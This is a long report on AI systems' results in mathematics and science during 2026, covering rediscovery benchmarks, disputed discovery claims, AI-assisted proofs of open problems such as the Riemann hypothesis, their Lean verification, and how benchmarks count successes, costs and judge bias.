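Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so a rediscovery test in those fields has to compare a model's prediction with a published finding. Two separate projects tried this in 2026. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they differed in almost everything else.

*The Singularity Gate*, an unfinished draft from May, contains 104 findings from five broad fields, each of which overturned or substantially revised what specialists had assumed. To be sure that none of the findings were in any model's training data, its developers first had to determine when each model's data ended, since companies' stated dates are vague. They asked the models about elections, sports finals and other dated events, week by week, until the models stopped answering correctly. They then searched for any trace of each finding before the latest cutoff among the five models, including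 in press releases, conference slides and obscure preprint servers. They rejected one candidate in statistical physics because the slides of a workshop talk had given the result months before the paper came out.

The questions also had to be worded carefully. Asking "What surprising counterexample disproves" a conjecture reveals that the conjecture is false, so the final version asks whether anyone can prove it, and why. The models could run code but not search the web. Two other language models then compared each reply with the paper's abstract and gave it up to five points for reasoning and up to five for outcome. The score is the product of the two, so a model that guesses the outcome without any relevant reasoning gets zero.

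Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 17.75%, GPT-5.5 scored 16.08%, and the other three models scored between 13.67% and 15.11%. No reply earned full marks. The scores look worse than the replies were because the ratings on two scales are multiplied, so a reply that gets two out of five on both scores 16%. The ranking also depends on the choice of judges. The developers dropped a third judge because it favoured Claude models, and with that judge included, GPT-5.5 falls from second place to last.

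The selection of findings is a bigger problem. If every finding overturned the prevailing view, then the prediction best supported by the older literature will usually be wrong, and a careful scientist would make it too. No scientists took the test, so nobody knows what a good human score is. I disagree with the draft that a model unable to predict known findings can't be expected to generate new ones, so I don't think failure proves that a model can't make discoveries. The record of 2026 is also evidence against that claim.

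Yao and colleagues count 14 problems that were open in January and for which AI systems had supplied the key mathematics by the end of June. Guessing which result a particular group will publish is a different task from finding a new result.

Scores were much higher in the second project. *A Benchmark for Scientific Reasoning* (Manso, 2026), a talk about joint work with Claudio Verdun and Neil Thompson, described a test on 260 papers from seven fields. Manso's group sampled papers at random from those that appeared after the model's cutoff and excluded any whose results couldn't be reached by reasoning alone, such as surveys and simulations. The model received each paper's question and only the premises needed to make it well posed. A judge checked its answer and steps against a list of points that any valid solution must contain. GPT-5.5 fully solved about 47% of the quantum physics papers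 and 22% of the general relativity papers. The share of papers fully solved rose about fivefold over roughly a year, from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.5.

Manso's papers were ordinary, and the premises narrowed the search, even without hinting at the answer, because whoever chose them knew which assumptions mattered. Manso also took a top-ranked institution as a sign that a paper was correct, but the physics audits found many wrong answers from well-qualified people. Manso added that checking limits and building on results are essential scientific work but "not the new idea itself".

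Even a small hint can change the outcome. According to the podcast Latent Space, the physicist Alex Lupsasca gave GPT-5 a problem from a paper published after the model's training cutoff, and got no answer. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, suggested trying a textbook warm-up problem first. GPT-5 solved that easily and then reproduced the paper's full result in eleven minutes. The model can't have remembered the paper. But Lupsasca knew the result when he chose the warm-up, and someone facing the problem for the first time would have had to guess which textbook exercise was relevant.

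### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

When an AI system is said to have made a discovery, nobody has prepared a clean test in advance to check whether it remembered the answer. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from a molecular biology laboratory it had set up earlier that year. Claude agents there read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test what the agents report. According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), a system of 950 agents searched for 21 hours and found a pattern of repeated sequences around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR gene editing.

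Some biologists objected that the claim was inflated. One wrote that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The harder work is finding out what the enzyme does and then getting it to do something useful. CNN (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that as of early October nobody knew what this enzyme does.

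A second objection was that the finding wasn't Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

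If Anthropic's reply is accurate, it rules out the two most direct ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents. It doesn't address human guidance, which matters because a scientist who tells 950 agents which family of enzymes to examine has already made much of the discovery. Coincidence is also possible, since both groups could search the same kinds of DNA data and the history of CRISPR gives everyone in the field a reason to look for repeats. The agents' dated instructions and logs would help outsiders choose between these explanations. The Copenhagen work was unpublished, so the pattern could be new to the literature even if Anthropic's agents were not the first to find it.

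### A model that stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a cleaner experiment, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Every current model has been trained on thousands of accounts of relativity, so its answers about the theory can't show whether it could have invented it. If the 1911 model derived the theory, that would be a real discovery. Many of the ingredients had been published by then, including the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and the geometry of curved spaces.

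Small models of this kind exist. GPT-1905 has 3.29 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and its developer trained it on about 40 billion tokens of digitised books and newspapers from before 1905. Its training texts include Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. A larger model called talkie, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on texts up to 1930. General relativity was well known by then, so a test of talkie would need a later discovery, such as that of the neutron in 1932. The programmer Simon Willison notes that talkie's developers list invention beyond the cutoff among their research aims, but they describe running a simpler experiment, which measured how unexpected short descriptions of historical events were, given the model's predictions.

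Neither model could fairly test Hassabis's question. Astra was trained on at least 250 times as much text as *GPT-1905*. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), Talkie's developers estimated that they could gather more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to match GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. A model at that level would almost certainly fail to derive general relativity, and its failure would be little evidence of what a model with Astra's abilities could do from the same sources.

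The hard part is getting a model to Astra's level without modern knowledge. Much of a current model's skill at reasoning comes from post-training on problems that people and other models wrote recently, and those problems contain modern concepts. Developers could use only mathematics known in 1911, where a program can check the answers, but the problems would need the same kind of audit as the findings in *The Singularity Gate*. A single misdated book could also spoil the test. The testers would have to avoid prompting the model to think about a falling lift, the image that helped Einstein connect gravity with acceleration.

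Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to rule out remembered answers with tests set in made-up universes, whose laws a model can't have read about. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes tests of whether AI systems can infer new rules, or only simple consequences of rules they have already seen. But if the designers build a universe by altering familiar equations, a model could succeed by trying the same alterations.

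## Which open problems has AI solved, and what did people contribute?

In 2026, AI systems settled a series of problems whose answers nobody could have leaked to them, from a question about points in the plane in May to the Riemann hypothesis in November. People's contributions ranged from a single typed instruction to weeks of steering by an expert.

### May to August

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, each point has 12 neighbours one unit away, four along the axes and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5², which makes about 6n pairs. Finer grids raise the number further, but it grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May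 an OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. The same month, according to Lean's news page, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Nexus had autonomously proved results on nine of Erdős's problems.

In July Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, each computed by a polynomial. One such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for the first map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original. To check a counterexample, one computes the determinant and shows that two different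 inputs give the same output, which means that nothing can undo the map.

According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the prompt for that work included words of encouragement. The post is mainly about an August result for which most of what a person supplied was encouragement.

That result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which takes a complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The inputs at which it returns zero, called its zeros, encode how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes have real part ½, and so lie on a single vertical line. No one had proved this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line.

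Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, and 30 tried and failed to find something new. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. Claude raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line to 67.2%, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

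The argument combines recent work by four number theorists with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It builds a quadratic form, which is a generalised sum of squares, in which zeros on the line contribute positive terms and zeros off it contribute negative ones. An inequality then bounds the number of independent terms using two averages that number theorists can compute.

Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. The paper, which has Claude as its author, credits Sumner with a role that sounds larger, saying he "posed the problem and guided the investigation". Either way, Claude made the mathematical choices, including the decision to pursue this easier target. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then worked out how the result related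 to earlier research and wrote a short note for experts.

The result was not a step towards the full hypothesis. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Oxford number theorist James Maynard said that no approach of this kind had a path to it. Even a proof for 100% of the zeros would allow rare exceptions, because infinitely many zeros can still make up 0% of the total.

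### September and October

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for determining whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Under the official wording, a solver can prove blow-up using a flow driven by a smooth outside force. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that blow-up can happen in this forced case.

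Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered the approach by constructing forced blow-ups in related fluid equations, and few other mathematicians were pursuing it. One of those few doubted that a model given only the problem statement would find the approach within days. If that doubt is justified, whoever pointed the model towards the forced version made a real contribution, even though the model produced the proof.

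Mathematicians working on these equations had begun to time-stamp their theorems with Lean proofs and leave the readable papers for later, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. But a Lean proof may not match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that this is true of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, according to a summary of their work in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement, but it does not show that the written argument is right.

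On 5 October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two assumptions that researchers in theoretical computer science had long used to argue that other problems can't be solved faster. The first concerns the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious method checks, for each pair, whether the list contains the number that would bring the sum to zero, which takes about n² steps. The assumption was that no method could bring the exponent below 2, but the new one brings it to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring overheads, so the improvement is of theoretical interest only. The second assumption concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places in a network, where the new method lowers the exponent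 from 3 to 2.9995.

Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof. The two human authors then simplified the proof and strengthened the result. In this case, the experts contributed mostly after the discovery.

On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results at once. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose reporting Torres summarises, found that most of them came from a single prompt. The best known is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It is about systems of equations that each link two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture holds that it is NP-hard to tell systems where almost all the equations can hold together from systems where almost none can. (A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions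 are quick to check.)

The conjecture matters because it implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve beyond a certain accuracy. One example is dividing a network into two parts so as to cut as many links as possible. A known algorithm always cuts at least about 87.8% of the maximum number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. The release also included a proof that L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to computation with very little memory, as Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*.

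OpenAI supplied Lean versions of some of the proofs, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports downloading all of the release's Lean proofs and finding them internally consistent. Checking consistency is the easier half of verification, because a consistent proof can still prove something other than the advertised theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on formal proofs, noted on 12 November that many of the October results had not yet gone through the tests that would rule this out.

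In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be. It says that a polynomial of low degree whose values stay between 0 and 1, but vary substantially, must have at least one variable with a large influence on the result. This implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs on most random inputs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote that human experts had since gone through and understood the proof.

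### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 primes below a million. The standard formula predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, and the square root of a million is 1,000. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then..." (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), and a proof makes all of them unconditional.

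Levent Alpöge, a number theorist, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem, and he had been working with Claude on number theory for months. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his timeline for the proof itself starts on 6 October with a result about a determinant in OpenAI's release and ends on 16 November.

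That result reminded Alpöge of Sergei Stepanov's method, which he had used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method bounds the number of points on a curve by building a polynomial that is zero several times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counted with repeats, so if each one counts at least three times, at most four are different. The number of times a zero counts is its multiplicity, and higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers, because defining it would require something like the derivative of a whole number.

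The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards the corresponding situation in the full problem. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or roughly a thousand for a sum up to a million. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge was also open about not yet having mastered large parts of the argument.

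An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), lays out the steps. The chains of lifts and a great deal of other number theory give an upper bound on a weighted sum over primes. The bound holds throughout certain ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. A zero to the right of the line would contradict the bound, so there are none there. The zeros that matter come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either. Almost all the difficulty is in proving the bound.

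Alpöge published no paper, only Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and four theorems that extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which play the role of the Riemann zeta function for primes in a regular sequence, such as those ending in 7. A prose version would have run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The announcement had put it at more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge later said was a joke and apologised for.

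Eight days earlier Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI system has written. Volunteers answered all four within about a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? The statement was already in Mathlib, and people had put it there in an earlier project, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Experts in number theory had vetted it, and Alpöge and Claude had no chance to choose a convenient wording.
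- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
- Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the hypothesis and depended only on Mathlib. Two programs compared it with Alpöge's theorem and found them identical.
- Could the proof be exploiting a bug in Lean? Several independently written checkers accepted the exported file. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one. The exported file contains no runnable code, so nothing malicious in the original could interfere with the checks.

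The two communities declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. On the same day Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished a separate check, which he describes on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems depend on.

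Some of the longest runs hadn't finished by then. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November the official comparison program was still checking the proof, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewrite of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, with the same five theorems. It was short enough for the strictest test to finish in five hours, and on 26 November all six of its kernels accepted the proof.

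Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took days, but awarding the Clay prize for it will take years. The rules require a solution to have been in a qualifying publication for at least two years and to have won general acceptance, according to *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑* in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times, 2026). Meanwhile, experts have started explaining the argument. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

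A human proof appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it a year earlier than planned because of the announcement. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Human, AI, or both

Besides the FrontierMath exam, Epoch AI keeps a list of unsolved problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. The list had 50 problems at the end of July. When one is solved, Epoch records whether people or AI solved it. Until September, it credited AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously, and counted every other solution as human.

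The symmetries of a polynomial's roots are the ways of exchanging the roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them. For example, x² − 2 has roots √2 and −√2, and swapping them is a symmetry. The inverse Galois problem is to find a polynomial with rational coefficients that has exactly a given collection of symmetries. The Mathieu group M23 is a collection of 10,200,960 ways to rearrange 23 objects. It is one of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to no general family, and it was the last of them for which nobody knew such a polynomial.

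Huang and colleagues solved it in the summer, working with AI. On 11 August Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. It required that the core ideas come unambiguously from AI, and the solvers' own accounts ruled that out. One had written that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear", and another credited the human members of the team with several of the key mathematical decisions.

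The next day Epoch AI marked a different problem as solved by AI, though three people had worked on it with Claude. The task was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. This was the smallest size for which nobody had found one. Epoch AI made the decision provisional in case the team later reported that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas.

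So one collaboration between people and AI was counted as a human solution and another as an AI solution, depending on how the participants described them. On 16 September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It did so because it had seen several problems that people solved by directing AI step by step and would probably not have solved without it. For a two-way count, Epoch AI now suggests treating these as AI solutions, which reverses the old default. A proof made the way Alpöge and Claude made theirs would have counted as human in August but would now count as AI in a two-way count.

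The new label is an improvement, but it covers a very wide range. The evidence for where a case falls in that range is also weak, because most of it comes from participants, some of whom work for companies that sell the model. When Anthropic describes Sumner's role as encouragement, or OpenAI attributes a result to one prompt, outsiders usually can't check.

Even an autonomous solution can depend heavily on earlier human work. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. The record was 29 until August, when Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November, AI-assisted searchers had searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32. All the new curves came from a technique that the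 Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. The number theorist Andrej Dujella called AI "a real participant in the search" but pointed out that a person had made the geometric object the search relied on.

The two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis come close to a comparison of guided and unguided work. In August, Claude tried to prove it with encouragement but no mathematical direction, and failed. In November, Claude succeeded with an expert choosing the approach. Alpöge's account of the early stages supports the view that the expert made the difference, but other things had also changed. OpenAI's determinant had appeared in between, the later effort lasted weeks instead of days, and the model may have improved. Nobody has reported giving the November model only the determinant and an instruction to prove the hypothesis.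 I guess that it would have failed without Alpöge, but I'm not very confident, because many of the October results needed only one prompt.

### What was still open in early December

Four of the seven Millennium problems remained at least partly open in late November, according to Yam News (2026). P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The Hodge conjecture concerns which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is that the rank of an elliptic curve can be determined from a function resembling the Riemann zeta function. The fourth is the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem, which requires a proof that every particle in a certain kind of quantum theory has at least some fixed positive mass. OpenAI had published partial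 results on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures.

Other questions are only partly open. Alpöge's proof covers Dirichlet L-functions, and he expects to extend it, but the hypothesis remains unproved for broader families of L-functions. Torres reports that on 20 November Tao described the proof of blow-up announced that day for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force as readable but incomplete. Nobody knows whether the rank of elliptic curves has a limit.

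This list is likely to be out of date soon. In late November, Liberty Times ran headlines about two more results. One was a proof by Claude that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open for 47 years, though mathematicians had yet to verify the proof. The other was an OpenAI result fixing the exponent for matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, at 2.25. Mowshowitz reports that betting markets put the chance of resolving P versus NP before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. He thought the jump was an overreaction, but that 5% had been too low.

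## How often does AI solve open problems when failures are counted?

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often AI systems succeed. A system that solves ten problems out of twelve and one that solves ten out of ten thousand can publish the same ten proofs. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complained that most of the public evidence about AI in mathematics doesn't come from controlled experiments. Tao listed four weaknesses, and Adamczewski and Bloom added the last one below:

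- "Successes are announced and failures are not", so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.
- Companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
- Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians helped the model.
- It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.
- Nobody tries the different models on the same problems, so nobody knows which of them could have solved a given one.

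A controlled test deals with most of this by fixing the problems in advance, giving every system the same budget and reporting every result. Several teams ran such tests in 2026. The best system in each test scored between 3% and 90%, depending mainly on which problems the testers chose.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

The strictest of these tests is FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's problem 1. Bloom had earlier criticised people for measuring AI progress by counting the problems it solved from his website, because the problems vary so much. Many of the ones AI solved were obscure and needed only a straightforward change to a well-known technique. For the benchmark, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and looked both difficult and interesting. He included only conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level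 journal.

Three of the 68 come from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has one conjecture for each. Another seven problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of members have the same sum. A single new insight about them could solve several problems at once, though Bloom would find that surprising.

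Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Astra solved two of the 68. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

Astra's first success was a proof of the conjecture in problem 126, which took 16 hours and cost $247. The problem concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set of n whole numbers. For {1, 2, 4}, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. The conjecture was that, as n grows, the number of these primes must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of log n. Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 74, which took 15 hours and cost $218. That problem is about networks of points and links in which linked points must have different colours. Erdős,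 András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if any n of its points could be coloured with two after deleting a few links, however slowly the number of deletions allowed grows with n. Astra proved that if this number grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough for the whole network.

The whole run had a budget of 68 × $300 = $20,400, so each of the two solutions cost about $10,200. Adamczewski and Bloom think this may be modest for an important open problem. The estimate is very rough because two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.4% and 10%, or a cost per solution between about $3,000 and $80,000.

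The testers also initially underestimated the costs. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so they charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Failed attempts therefore really cost $545 to $572 each. The testers corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded the $405 disproof of problem 1. That disproof cost less than the $500 prize Erdős offered for it, but the whole run, with its 65 failures, cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions, including the disproof, or a little over $12,000 per solution.

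The testers then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts, including the original run, at over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. Besides problem 1, the newly solved problems were problem 571, about how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern, and problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture. The conjecture is that a network with enough links must contain every tree (a connected network without loops) of a certain size.

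In repeated attempts, success depended much more on the problem than on luck. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. Four of its ten attempts on problems 1, 548 and 571 succeeded, and all 172 attempts on 56 other problems failed. Astra may still be able to solve some of those 56, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

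These scores probably understate Astra's mathematical ability, because it also had to write its proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it needed a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain. A model with a $300 budget could find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. The benchmark also gives no credit for partial results. If a model showed that an Erdős conjecture implied a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians would often accept that as a resolution, but the model would score nothing.

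By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems (25%) in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had been solved by someone, with or without AI, according to its running list. Astra's official score eight weeks earlier was 3%. OpenAI's October release solved many of the problems at once. Bloom had fixed the set of problems in August, before anyone knew which would be solved, so nobody could raise the 25% by leaving out the hard ones. But the 25% is a poor measure of efficiency, because the running list doesn't record what the outside solutions cost or how many attempts they took.

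### Checking programs and AI judges

One way to avoid the cost of Lean is to choose problems whose answers an ordinary program can check. Each problem in FrontierMath Open Problems, the list of 50 that includes the Mathieu group and Hadamard matrix problems, asks for a specific object or algorithm that can be checked this way. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed the problems and an editorial board rated their importance on four levels. At the lowest level, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution at the highest level would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. Each model gets four tries at each problem, with web search and up to a million tokens of output per try.

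Some of these problems probably can't be solved. The checking programs can confirm that an object has the right properties, but not that no such object exists. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which is impossible if the conjecture is true. Epoch AI roughly guesses that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable, or about 5 to 20. The checking programs can also be faulty, and Epoch AI removed two problems in July for that reason. It doesn't publish percentage scores, because it retires each problem once somebody solves it. The list shows which problems AI has solved, but not each model's success rate.

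OpenProblemBench, the set of 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, uses AI models as judges instead. Li and colleagues gave seven systems up to 12 hours per problem without internet access. Four models then judged each of the 574 solutions, with no correct answer to compare it with. Astra solved 14.0% of the problems on average, and the others solved 2.4% to 7.0%.

These numbers depend heavily on the judge. Two judges credited Astra with nine solutions, one with 13 and one with 15, and all four agreed on only eight. The judge that counted 15 was GPT-5.6 Sol, which, like Astra, is an OpenAI model. It also credited itself with seven, more than any other judge did. It counted one to three solutions each for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, while the other judges counted five to seven. It may favour arguments like its own, or just follow them better.

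Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low success rate. If a system solved none of the 82 problems, a judge that wrongly accepts one in ten incorrect solutions would still credit it with about eight. That error rate is plausible. The AI grader that Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) built for proofs in theoretical computer science in *TCS-Bench* agreed with human experts a little over 90% of the time, even though it could see the published proof. Until experts have read the OpenProblemBench solutions, the eight problems that all the judges agreed were solved seem a safer count than the average.

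One of those eight shows how a complete solution can differ from a good attempt. The problem concerns networks in which every point has the same even number of links, d, and the number of ways to give each link a direction so that equally many links point into and out of every point. A formula by Linus Pauling approximates this number, and the open question was whether its error per point shrinks to zero as d grows, however large the network is. Qwen3.8-Max proved this only for networks that aren't too large compared with d, while Astra found a bound on the error that doesn't depend on the size of the network.

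Astra did much worse in mathematics than in physics. One of the judges credited it with solving one of the 46 mathematics problems and eight of the 36 physics problems. Li and colleagues attribute much of this gap to how they selected the problems. They wanted solutions that were relatively easy to check, and in mathematics this led them to broad, famous conjectures, including Goldbach's, from 1742. Many of the physics problems instead ask for an extension of a specific recent construction.

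TCS-Bench is a useful comparison, although its problems are not open. Its 300 tasks are theorems from papers published between 2020 and 2026 at three leading computer science conferences. The model sees a paper's definitions and some of its earlier results, and must prove the theorem. Hiding the intermediate steps makes the test harder. GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68% of the theorems. Some of the papers may have been in the models' training data, so the scores could partly reflect recall.

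Scores on TCS-Bench can also depend heavily on the budget and set-up. Claude Opus 5 scored only 33%, but it ran out of tokens before answering 162 of the 300 tasks. It was right on about 71% of the tasks it finished, though these may have been the easier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30% on its own and 54% inside Colosseum, a Google program that tries several strategies, breaks the theorem into parts and revises the result. Combining Colosseum runs on two different Gemini models raised the score to 71%. Paparas and colleagues let one model criticise the other's proof, because they had found that models judge their own proofs poorly but other models' proofs fairly well.

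### First Proof

The First Proof project pays experts to grade the answers. Mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved in their own research but haven't published. This guarantees that each problem has a fairly short solution.

In the trial round in February, the organisers published ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. Nobody verified how much people had helped the models. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct. The company had at first believed a sixth was correct, but changed its mind after mathematicians examined it. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported that the companies' internal efforts did far better in that round than their public models.

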